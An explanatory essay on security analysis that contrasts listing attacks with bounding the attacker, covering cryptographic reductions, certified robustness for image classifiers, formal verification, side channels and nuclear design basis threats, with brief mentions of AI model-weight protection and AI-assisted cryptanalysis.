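# Bounding the Adversary Instead of Listing Attacks: Design Basis Threats, Attacker Classes, Inability Arguments and Defence in Depth

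## Listing attacks and bounding the attacker

Security analysts assess whether a defence will hold against people who want to defeat it. The most common method is scenario enumeration, in which an analyst lists the attacks that seem possible and checks the defence against each one. The alternative is to set a bound, which is a stated limit on an attacker's resources, on the abilities of a system that might do harm, or on the effect any attack can have. The defender then claims that the defence holds against everything within the limit, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

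Cryptographers and nuclear regulators have long set bounds on the attacker. The nuclear version is called the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it in *Design-basis threat (DBT)* as a description of the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a security system must protect against. More recently the idea has spread to artificial intelligence, where developers often need to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions.

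### What a list leaves out

Suppose the owner of a two-tonne bronze statue in a walled yard lists the ways to steal it. A thief might climb the wall at night, so the owner runs wire along the top. A thief might come in with the day's visitors, so the owner posts a guard at the gate. Somebody might bribe the guard, so the owner puts two guards on each shift. The owner can test each of these defences but can't test whether the list is complete.

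*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gave the method its standard form for engineered systems such as reactors. In a risk analysis, analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it happens. Each line of the resulting table is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and the damage it does, and the risk is defined as the whole table. Critics of a large study of reactor accidents had objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any written list is finite, so some scenarios are left out. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding one more line to the table, "other", for everything not yet thought of. Analysts can then estimate its probability from evidence, as they would for any other line. They always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that no such scenario has happened so far, or it would already be on the list.

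For accidents, this reply is stronger than it looks. Suppose that unforeseen accidents happen at a constant rate, and that a group of plants has run for a hundred plant-years without one. The probability of such a record would be below 1 per cent if the true rate were one in twenty plant-years, and about 95 per cent if it were one in two thousand. The record is therefore strong evidence against high rates, but it can't distinguish one in two thousand from one in a million, which matters if the accident is bad enough. Concern about incompleteness has also persisted. In a 2018 keynote, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick named it as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out over all others, but mostly blamed analysts and managers who know how to do fuller assessments and don't do them. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes the quantitative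 method as relying on a complete set of known failure scenarios or classes of scenarios.

The "other" line is much weaker against an attacker. A pipe's chance of bursting doesn't depend on whether an analyst listed the burst, but a thief chooses a route based on what the owner has guarded, and a competent thief looks for gaps in the owner's list. The analyst can therefore no longer assume a constant rate, so the clean record loses most of its value. Earlier thieves may not have wanted the statue or may not have found the gap, and the first one who does both can use it the next night. For data, even the record is doubtful, because a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place and the owner may never notice.

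*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses a checksum, a short number computed from a message, to illustrate how accidents differ from attacks. Alice sends Bob a message with its checksum. If noise on the line corrupts the message, the checksum Bob calculates will almost always differ from the one Alice sent, and he will discard the message. An adversary who alters the message can also compute a new checksum to match, so Bob's check won't detect the change.

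Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), drew the same contrast between two imaginary machines: Murphy's computer, which goes wrong at random, and Satan's, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They were writing about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify one another. A designer can check a protocol for familiar mistakes, they wrote, but every so often someone finds a new one. Two of the flaws they describe went unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years in published protocols only a few messages long.

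Even if the list were complete, Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the probabilities assigned to the attacks could be wrong. In one of their examples, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, but any ranking they produce will be wrong because the attacker knows it and uses it to choose. The attacker skips the top two because the defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, then carries out the third.

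In their other main example, the attacker doesn't need to see the defender's analysis. Two attacks are possible, each on a different target. A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6, and a success against an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which saves 900,000 of the million, or both targets lightly, which saves 800,000 at either. A conventional analysis puts the whole budget on B's target because B is more likely to succeed. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.4 it wouldn't, and the attacker turns to A. Heavy protection of B's target then saves 540,000 lives in expectation and light protection of both saves 576,000, so the conventional analysis leads the defender to the worse option even though it lists every possible attack.

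In network security, *Adversary-as-Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that threat catalogues can't represent an attacker who shifts effort when the defender strengthens one point, because analysts fix the entries and their scores before considering the defence. The paper instead models an attacker who spends a limited budget wherever it does most damage. This is a step towards a bound, since the analyst specifies the attacker's resources but not how the attacker uses them.

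### What a bound claims

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". They wrote that it is hard to prove that a system meets such a requirement, because the designer must show that the design anticipates every possible threat. Bounding the attacker is an attempt to meet the requirement without anticipating the threats one by one.

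To enumerate attacks, a defender lists a finite number of them and claims that the defence stops each one. To bound the attacker, the defender instead sets a limit on what an attack can require and claims that the defence stops every attack within that limit, whoever invents it. An analyst can check the listed attacks one by one, but can't do the same for every attack within a limit because they can't all be listed. The defender therefore needs an argument based on something all those attacks have in common.

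For the statue, that something is its weight. If the owner can rely on nobody being able to move it without a crane and twenty minutes, it no longer matters whether thieves come over the wall, through the gate or up through a tunnel.

Software designers use a milder version of the same approach, which keeps the list but makes omissions from it safer. Saltzer and Schroeder advise that a system should refuse access by default and list the cases in which it grants access. If the designer forgets a case, the system refuses a legitimate user, who complains. If the system listed the forbidden cases instead, a forgotten case would let an intruder in, perhaps without anyone finding out.

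The limit itself can fall on different things, and the evidence a defender needs changes accordingly.

A bound on the attacker's resources limits the people, money, time, equipment and skill the attacker can bring. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An intruder who types each guess at a terminal, at five seconds a guess, needs about 26 days of continuous typing to try them all. An intruder with a machine that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. The two estimates differ only in what they assume about the attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that, for all such calculations, attackers who find a head-on attack hopeless will wait for a hardware fault or search for a programming error, and that reliable estimates of how long this will take are very hard to make. RAND, a US research organisation, applies resource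 bounds to the theft of model weights by sorting attacking operations into classes.

A bound on the abilities of a system that might do harm applies to the possible source of that harm, which may be a tool in somebody's hands or may itself behave like an adversary. The wiki entry *AI safety mindset* (2017) compares the designer of a smarter-than-human AI to a cryptographer, since both must reckon with clever routes they did not foresee. In an inability argument, the bound is that a model is too weak to cause a given harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Such an argument is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The term comes from safety engineering. According to Anderson's *Safety and Security*, safety engineers typically go from a hazard analysis to a safety case, while security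 engineers go from a threat model to a security policy.

A bound on effect requires no assumption about who the attacker is or how skilled they are. For example, if a shopkeeper empties the till every hour so that it never holds more than £500, an armed robber, a dishonest cashier or a customer with forged refund slips can take at most £500 from it at a time. The bound covers only the specified effect, so the robber may still hurt the cashier. For model weights, the equivalent would be a physical cap on how fast data can leave a building.

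### The three conditions

Any of these bounds needs further premises before it protects anything. For the statue, where a guard walks past every fifteen minutes, the owner's argument runs like this:

1. The bound covers the real adversary. Nobody who wants the statue can have both a crane and twenty undisturbed minutes.
2. The defence holds against everything within the bound. Nobody who lacks either the crane or the twenty minutes can take the statue.
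3. The bound stays true over time. The first premise will still hold next year and the year after.

If all three are true, the statue is safe from theft. Each can fail while the others stand.

The first fails if the yard's own maintenance manager hires a crane, calls the job a restoration, and tells the guards to expect it. The manager is an insider, a person with authorised access who commits or helps a malicious act. The owner was wrong about who might come, although the statue's weight and the calculation about cranes are still correct.

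The second fails if thieves with no crane cut up the bronze with torches and take it away in pieces. These thieves are well within the bound, so the owner's argument should have covered them. It didn't because the owner assumed that every thief would lift the statue whole, which people who want scrap metal don't need to do.

The third premise can fail even if the argument was correct when the owner wrote it down. For example, the owner might later cut the patrols to one an hour, and a local firm might start renting crane lorries to anyone with a driving licence. Although this premise is the first with a date attached, the two are worth keeping separate because they need different evidence. A survey of today's thieves can support the first premise without showing how long it will hold.

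The margin between the limit and the real adversary also matters. In *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, which concerns nuclear sites, Durán, Wyss and colleagues point out that small changes in an adversary close to a defence's breaking point greatly change the chance that the defence works, while far from that point even large changes make little difference. If the guard passed every nineteen minutes, the owner's argument would be sound but nearly useless, since a crew that lifted the statue two minutes faster could finish between patrols. With a patrol every five minutes, the owner could badly misjudge the crew's speed and still keep the statue.

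Whoever sets the bound may be tempted to include only attackers they can defend against. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (2022) complains that researchers all too often treat an attacker as realistic only when they can prove security against it or find a technical remedy. Choosing a bound this way makes the second premise easy to establish but gives no evidence about whether the first is true.

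Defence in depth is the use of several protective layers so that the failure of one does not cause the loss. It differs in kind from a bound. The owner hides a tracking device in the statue's base and sends photographs to scrap dealers and auction houses. These measures don't make any of the premises more likely to be true, but are meant to help if a premise turns out to be false or if the owner's list of attacks omitted the one that happened. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends this approach to AI developers, adopting the NRC's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

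### Where a list can come back

Bounding the attacker is meant to free the defender from listing attack scenarios. A particular bound may not achieve this, because someone may still need a list to choose the limit or to test the defence against it.

The owner presumably chose the limit of a crane and twenty minutes by picturing some thefts and asking what each would need. If so, the limit still rests on a list of attacks, and that list left out the cutting torch. Some limits have a firmer basis. One can calculate how many four-letter passwords there are, for example, without imagining any attacks.

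Durán and colleagues describe the usual measure of physical security at nuclear sites as the probability that the design basis adversary fails even when attempting the most advantageous attack. In practice, analysts estimate this by assessing a range of scenarios and taking the one in which the defence does worst. Missing a scenario can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, so an incomplete list can make the defence look better than it is. Red teams, groups of people who play the attacker, widen the search but don't complete it. War games don't complete it either. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that a war game typically follows the one scenario that results from the players' choices, though other choices would have led to many other scenarios.

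An argument that bounds the attacker can still be sound if it includes a list of attacks. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* combines the two in a study of the phone systems that warn people of contact with an infected person. The researchers ask a theorem-proving program to show that a system has some security property. When the program finds an attack instead, they describe the general pattern behind it, add that pattern to a list of exceptions, and run the program again. They repeat this until the program proves that every possible attack on the property matches a pattern on the list. Each pattern can be quite specific, for example that the attacker must compromise one phone that was near the victim's during the critical period, so its risk can be estimated. The list is complete only within the formal model of the system, and the researchers say that the risk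 of an attack from outside the attacker model is harder to quantify.

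## Proofs that cover every attack within a model

If the limits on an attacker are defined mathematically, it can be possible to prove that no attack within them succeeds. Cryptographers have worked towards such proofs since the early 1980s. The reason, according to Goldreich (2006) in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, is that attackers usually do something the designer didn't expect, so the only defensible assumptions are about their computing abilities, not their strategy. Researchers in machine learning and software verification have since proved similar theorems about image classifiers and computer programs.

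### Limits on computing time

A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tries 10¹⁸ keys a second needs 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try them all. That is about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The chance of finding the key within a year is about one in 10¹³.

That calculation covers only attackers who guess keys, and a cleverer attacker might find a pattern that lets them skip most of the work. Cryptographers therefore define security as a limit on what any possible method can achieve. In the version called concrete security, a scheme is secure for given t and ε if every algorithm that runs in time t has advantage at most ε in a specified game.

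In the usual game for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages of the same length. A referee tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it with a secret key and gives the attacker the result. The attacker then has to work out which message was encrypted. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the advantage is the amount by which the attacker's chance of being right exceeds one half. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) adds a third number, q, which limits how many queries the attacker can make, for example to honest users of the scheme.

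A badly chosen game makes the theorem worthless. For example, Goldreich cites a definition in some texts that requires only that an attacker can't recover the secret key. A "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets this requirement.

### How a reduction works

Nobody can test every algorithm, and computer scientists don't understand efficient computation well enough to prove most of these limits outright. So they assume that some simpler problem is hard, then show that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve that problem. This second step is called a reduction.

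Take a cipher that stretches its 128-bit key into a long string of bits, the keystream. Wherever the keystream has a 1 the cipher flips the corresponding bit of the message, and wherever it has a 0 the cipher leaves the bit alone. The assumption is that no algorithm running in time t can tell a keystream from a string of fair coin tosses with advantage greater than ε. Now suppose that somebody has a program, A, that wins the two-message game with advantage greater than ε. A second program, B, can use A to break the assumption:

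1. B receives a string that is either a keystream or coin tosses, and has to identify which.
2. B runs A and acts as the referee. A supplies two messages, and B picks one at random and encrypts it with the string.
3. A guesses which message B picked.
4. If A is right, B answers "keystream". If A is wrong, B answers "coin tosses".

When the string is a keystream, A plays its usual game and is right with probability greater than ½ + ε. When the string is coin tosses, every ciphertext is equally likely whichever message B picked, so A is right exactly half the time. B therefore answers "keystream" more often for keystreams than for coin tosses, by a margin greater than ε. If the assumption is true (with a little extra time allowed for B's own work), B can't exist, so A can't exist either.

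The argument uses nothing about A except its running time and its success rate. That is why it covers attacks that nobody has invented.

Some reductions are much less efficient than this one. If B had to run A 2⁴⁰ times, an assumption that holds against 2¹²⁸ steps of computation would rule out only attackers who take fewer than 2⁸⁸ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2⁸⁸ steps take about ten years, while 2¹²⁸ steps take about 10¹³ years. Koblitz and Menezes warn that a large loss of this kind, which cryptographers call a tightness gap, can make a correct proof meaningless for the key sizes people use. They also point out that the classic definitions consider only a single user. An attacker who targets n users at once often has about n times the chance of breaking into at least one account for roughly the same effort.

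### Certified limits on altered images

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Researchers proposed many defences and tested them against the attacks they knew. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that later work showed 18 of these defences were weaker than first reported. Scenario enumeration had overstated the strength of the defences, as it usually does, and this led some researchers to look for a guarantee that would cover every small change.

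Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best-known guarantee of this kind, for a technique that others had introduced. Their system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the winning label to at least a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half, then no change to the image smaller than

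R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the system's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

R is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A distance of 1.0 can turn one black pixel white, or change a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Even a distance of 1.16 changes each value by less than one step when spread equally over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a picture 224 pixels square.

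The proof bounds how far the winning label's share of the vote can fall. Changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, placed so that exactly 99 per cent of the original cloud gets the winning label. After the shift, the label's share is Φ(2.33 − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above the mean. This share is about 63 per cent at d = 1.0, so the label still wins, and it reaches 50 per cent at d = 1.16. With any other classifier that has the same starting share, the label keeps at least as much of the vote, so the guarantee holds even for a neural network that nobody understands.

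In practice nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which left at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they could certify a correct answer for 49 per cent of test images at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. The system used at radius 3.0 labelled 44 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the one used at 0.5. The program that samples the votes abstains when they are too close, so an attacker within the radius can still make it abstain often with a suitable change.

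Later researchers improved the training and tried other kinds of noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions whose certified region extends further in some directions than in others, along with negative results about what smoothing can achieve. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites one follow-up paper on a "curse of dimensionality" and another on smoothing designed for specific image transformations. Certifying one transformation at a time means listing attacks again, although each guarantee still covers every case of its transformation.

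### Programs that never crash

In formal verification, an engineer describes a program and the machine it runs on mathematically, states a property, and proves that the program has it. Suppose a program copies a message of n characters into a space with room for 100. A tester can try many messages, but a verifier can cover all of them by proving that the program rejects any n above 100 before copying, starts copying at position 1, advances one position at a time, and stops at n. The program therefore never writes past position 100, however long the message is.

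Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with another company, Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and inputs under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

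It matters little that a language model wrote the proofs because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid. If the model produces nonsense, it has to try again. Working on compiled code also means that engineers do not have to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for proving the behaviour of an entire Linux program at the level of machine instructions on x86 processors.

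A proof still depends on the description of the machine and the statement of the property. Anthropic's proofs assume a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment, and they establish that the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program with this property can still send a password to the wrong person. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green similarly says of mathematical results that a machine can check the proof, but it often takes a human expert to check that the theorem is the right one.

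Verified code also runs alongside other code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a hostile account of the verification company Cryspen, describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in one of its internal components. It made no difference to users which layer the bug was in. Cryspen's own *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that another verified library, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux, benefited from ordinary code review and testing.

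### Channels outside the model

The attacker in the two-message game sees only messages and ciphertexts. A real attacker may also time the device that does the encrypting. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that these timings can reveal a secret key, because many devices take slightly longer over some keys than others. Power consumption, radio emissions and error messages can also leak information. Cryptographers call all of these, including timing, side channels. They don't contradict a proof about the game, because the game doesn't include them.

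Some cryptographers have added side channels to the model by assuming that the attacker learns at most a fixed share of the key, say half its bits, and proving that the scheme survives. Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could know that a real attack will stay under that limit, when leakage depends on how the device is built and how close the attacker can get. They think a general model is hopeless and that designers have to counter side channels case by case. Even then, a defence against one attack can make another easier, because dummy steps that disguise a device's timing can help an attacker who deliberately induces faults. On this view, designers still need a list of known attacks for whatever the proof does not cover.

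This problem recurred in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its way of combining encryption with authentication was secure, but only for a simplified version that left out the padding added to messages. Two years later other researchers published an attack that exploited the padding. The designers changed the protocol in 2006, and a 2011 proof covered the revised version, assuming that a failed decryption never reveals its cause. In 2013 an attack inferred the cause from small differences in timing. The 2018 version of TLS dropped that mode of encryption.

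Bluetooth had a similar failure without any side channel. A 2009 proof covered a version in which two devices check the values they exchange in full, but real devices checked only part of them. In 2018, two researchers used this difference to attack every implementation.

A definition can also go out of date. The standard definition of security for digital signatures dates from 1984, when people expected them to do the job of handwritten signatures and nobody worried that a stranger might claim someone else's signature as their own. Some schemes that meet the definition allow this, and a cheat in an online lottery would want to do it. In 2015 a flaw of this kind turned up in a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, which fixed the protocol before deploying it.

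### The dispute over provable security

Because of cases like these, cryptographers have long argued about the value of security proofs. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently produces misleading papers. Goldreich's essay was a reply to this article, which had appeared online in 2006. He argued that rigour matters more in cryptography than elsewhere, because an informal argument relies on the designer's intuition when the adversary's intuition is what matters. He also wrote that when a scheme with a proof fails, the definition is usually at fault, and that schemes built on intuition have failed far more often.

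The TLS case fits both accounts. Krawczyk's deduction was correct and the flaw was in his model, as Goldreich would expect. But the paper's abstract also assured users that existing implementations were safe. Koblitz and Menezes object most to this kind of assurance, because people who hear the word "proof" stop checking. They would prefer the word "argument", but they still value proofs for enforcing precision and ruling out whole categories of attack.

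The two sides differ more sharply over what to do where no theorem applies. Goldreich regards ad hoc measures as very dangerous. Koblitz and Menezes recommend keeping some of them as a safety margin, and they have a good example. When Krawczyk designed a variant of an existing key-agreement protocol, he left out a validation step because his proof didn't seem to need it. The original designers had included the step to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to it. The proof also had flaws, so a better one might have shown that the step was necessary. But keeping the step as a safety margin would have stopped the attack even without such a proof.

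### Attackers who ignore the limit

Attackers are harder to define for image classifiers. We can reasonably assume that no attacker has 10¹³ years, but we have no comparable reason to assume that an attacker will change an image only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where the attacker's changes would have to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because the viewers won't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

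The limit is also a poor match for human perception. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most pictures it is a very large change by the measure used in the smoothing theorem.

Gilmer and colleagues were criticising earlier papers, but their objection also applies to Cohen and colleagues, who prove that if one knows only how the classifier votes under bell-curve noise, the changes one can certify are exactly those within distance R. The shape of this limit therefore comes from the noise they chose, not from evidence about attackers. Researchers on exposure notification complained of the same habit in their own field, where an attacker counts as realistic only if somebody can prove security against it. The theorem is still true and rules out one family of attacks completely, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that small changes may be worth studying for reasons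 other than security. But the certificate protects the owner of a system under attack only against changes within R, and the attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

### Problems that turn out to be easier

A reduction guarantees security only if the underlying problem is hard. Koblitz and Menezes list several hardness assumptions that failed soon after cryptographers began to rely on them. In one case, designers claimed that an attack on their scheme would take at least 2⁸⁰ steps, but other researchers recovered private keys in 5 minutes for one choice of settings and 30 minutes for another.

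Those problems were new and few people had studied them. The evidence that older problems are hard is that many capable people have tried for decades to solve them and failed. This is much better evidence than a clean record at a site that perhaps nobody ever attacked. But it shows only that the problems were too hard for the people who tried and published, because an intelligence agency that solved one would have kept quiet.

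Researchers now also use AI systems to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two results that researchers obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improves an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

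On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies had reported them to the US government, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics.

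A weakness of this kind does not invalidate any reduction. Program B still solves the underlying problem whenever A breaks the scheme, but if the problem is easier than people thought, B's existence no longer contradicts anything. The loss of security depends on how much easier the problem is, and the companies gave no figures. Against the 128-bit key, an attack a thousand times faster than guessing would still take ten billion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second, while one 2⁶⁰ times faster would take about five minutes.

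The weaknesses were always there, so the hardness assumption was at least partly wrong from the day cryptographers adopted it. Systems that relied on it may still have protected people for as long as nobody could find the flaw. In that practical sense, the bound stopped being true over time.

The remedy is to move to problems that nobody has weakened. In a July passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green thought the timing was lucky, because the world was already replacing its older algorithms and AI could test the new ones before everyone depended on them. He made an exception for the possibility that AI might undermine all the hard problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migration up to the first half of 2027, from a date several years away. Migration protects only what they encrypt afterwards. Anyone who has recorded traffic encrypted with a weakened algorithm can keep it until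 an attack becomes practical, so the old assumption has to hold for as long as those messages need to stay secret.

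## The design basis threat in nuclear security

A design basis threat (DBT) is a state's official description of the adversary that the operator of a nuclear site must build defences to defeat. Nobody can calculate how many armed people might attack a nuclear power station, or what they would bring, the way a cryptographer can count the keys an attacker has to try. The state therefore has to choose these limits, using intelligence, judgement and some view of what protection is worth.

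The main international guidance is *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2021. States don't have to follow it.

### From intelligence to a limit

Developing a design basis threat starts with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces, customs officers and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about people who might attack nuclear sites, including their numbers, weapons, money, skills, willingness to die and contacts among the staff. They also consider attacks on other critical infrastructure, and abilities that seem credible but that nobody has demonstrated. At this stage the IAEA wants them to describe adversaries rather than particular attacks.

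Suppose a country has one power reactor, on a river. Its assessment describes a separatist army that fights in groups of twelve riflemen, a terrorist cell of three people with training in explosives, a gang that cuts open safes, a protest movement, and a maintenance technician with a grudge. Officials turn this into a DBT in five tasks:

1. They screen the threats. They ask who could cause an unacceptable release of radiation, and then who might want to. The protesters can block the gate but can't damage the cooling system, so officials drop them. The gang has good tools but steals things it can sell, so officials may drop it too. The IAEA urges caution about excluding a capable group only because it seems to lack a motive, and wants a written reason for each exclusion so that officials can reconsider it if new information arrives.
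2. They collate the attributes of the adversaries that remain. The separatists and the terrorist cell might go under "armed attackers" and the technician under "insiders". Officials then describe what an adversary of each type could credibly do.
3. They adjust the attributes for policy. If intelligence on the separatists is thin, officials might assume fifteen riflemen instead of twelve. They might also assume a smaller quantity of explosives if protection against the full quantity would cost too much.
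4. They tailor the description to the site. This reactor is on a river, so the attackers get a boat. For a shipment of fuel, officials would consider the route and the vehicles.
5. They finalise the document. Other agencies and affected parties comment on it, and one designated authority decides what goes in.

The limit therefore still starts from a list, but of adversaries instead of attacks. If the agencies don't know about a group, its abilities affect the DBT only through whatever allowance officials make for what they don't know.

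Officials also have to keep the DBT up to date, the third condition that any bound must meet. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, or earlier if, for example, an attack somewhere changes the assessment of the threat. When a threat rises too fast for a full revision, a state can order operators to take extra measures agreed with them beforehand. In the United States, NRC staff give the commissioners a report on the threat environment every 12 months, according to the agency's *Threat Assessment*.

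### What a DBT contains

A DBT can be as simple as a completed form. The IAEA's model has columns for armed and unarmed adversaries and a row for each attribute. The NRC has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979 and now has two. Power reactors must defend against the one for sabotage, and fuel plants that hold weapons-usable material must defend against the one for theft. The public wording of both is in *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

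| Attribute | What a state enters in the IAEA model | Public US wording for sabotage, from the eCFR |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A number for each column | No number; one group, several groups, or individuals at separate entry points |
| Planning and knowledge | Diversions, attacks by smaller groups at once, knowledge of the layout | Military skills, diversions, and enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters |
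| Willingness to kill or die | Yes or no for each | Willing to kill or be killed |
| Inside help | Active or passive, violent or not, and the insider's job | Active, passive or both; may disable alarms or join the violence |
| Weapons | Automatic, semi-automatic, side arms or knives | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy |
| Explosives | Type and quantity | Hand-carried charges, and a vehicle bomb on land or water; no quantities |
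| Approach | Air, road, rail, water or underground | Land and water vehicles |
| Computer attack | Tools, expertise, persistence, influence over suppliers | "A cyber attack", with no details |

The public US wording of the DBT leaves out the quantities that matter most to a designer. A car bomb and a lorry bomb are both "land vehicle bombs", but they call for very different barriers. The figures are secret for a good reason, since an attacker who knew how many attackers the DBT assumes would know how many people to bring. But outsiders then can't check whether the DBT covers the real adversary, for example whether it assumes enough attackers. Cryptographers, by contrast, publish their attacker models, so anyone can object that a model omits timing or padding.

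Computer attack is the least developed part of the public text. Li, Rowland and Hewes, in *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities*, propose three classes of attacker that could help regulators write a DBT for such attacks. The least capable know ordinary information technology and could flood a network so that operators lose contact with the plant's controllers. The next class also understands industrial control systems and could forge a command that stops a controller. The most capable also know the physical process at the particular plant and could show operators a normal water level while the real one is abnormal.

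Li and colleagues rank attackers by knowledge because ready-made attack software has lowered the skill and commitment an attack requires. They argue that the remaining barrier to severe harm is knowledge of the plant. But they assume, and don't show, that attackers without this knowledge can't cause an unacceptable release of radiation. A regulator who adopted the model would need separate evidence for this, because the limit depends on it.

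### How officials choose the limit

When officials judge what an adversary could do, the IAEA tells them to ignore the site's existing defences. Suppose the reactor building has a steel door that nobody can open with hand tools, and officials therefore exclude every group that has only hand tools. The DBT would then give the operator no reason to keep the steel door, and the operator might replace it with a cheaper one. The excluded groups could then get in, even though the site would still comply with its DBT. The rule also makes it harder for officials to count only the attackers that a defence can already stop.

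Officials also have to combine attributes credibly, rather than give one adversary the largest numbers, the best weapons and the greatest skill found in any group. In the example, that would produce twelve explosives experts. No intelligence report describes such a group, yet the operator would have to pay for protection against it. It might not be the worst case either. A dozen people are harder to hide than three, so a site that could defeat the dozen might still miss a small team that enters quietly. A DBT may therefore need to describe several types of adversary.

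Deciding which adversaries are credible is difficult because officials mostly judge from combinations of attributes they have already seen, and a separatist group without explosives experts could hire some next month. The IAEA partly addresses this by asking scenario writers to consider whether different adversaries might cooperate.

To save money, officials may set the limit below what they believe an adversary could do. The IAEA lets them weigh the cost of protection against the benefits of a site and the harm from a successful attack. They may also compare the site with others that could cause similar harm, such as stores of chemicals or explosives. A reasonable argument for this is that, if an attack on either could kill the same number of people, another million spent on guards might save more lives at a poorly guarded chemical works than at a reactor. Officials can also raise the limit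 because they doubt the intelligence or want to keep the confidence of the public and neighbouring states.

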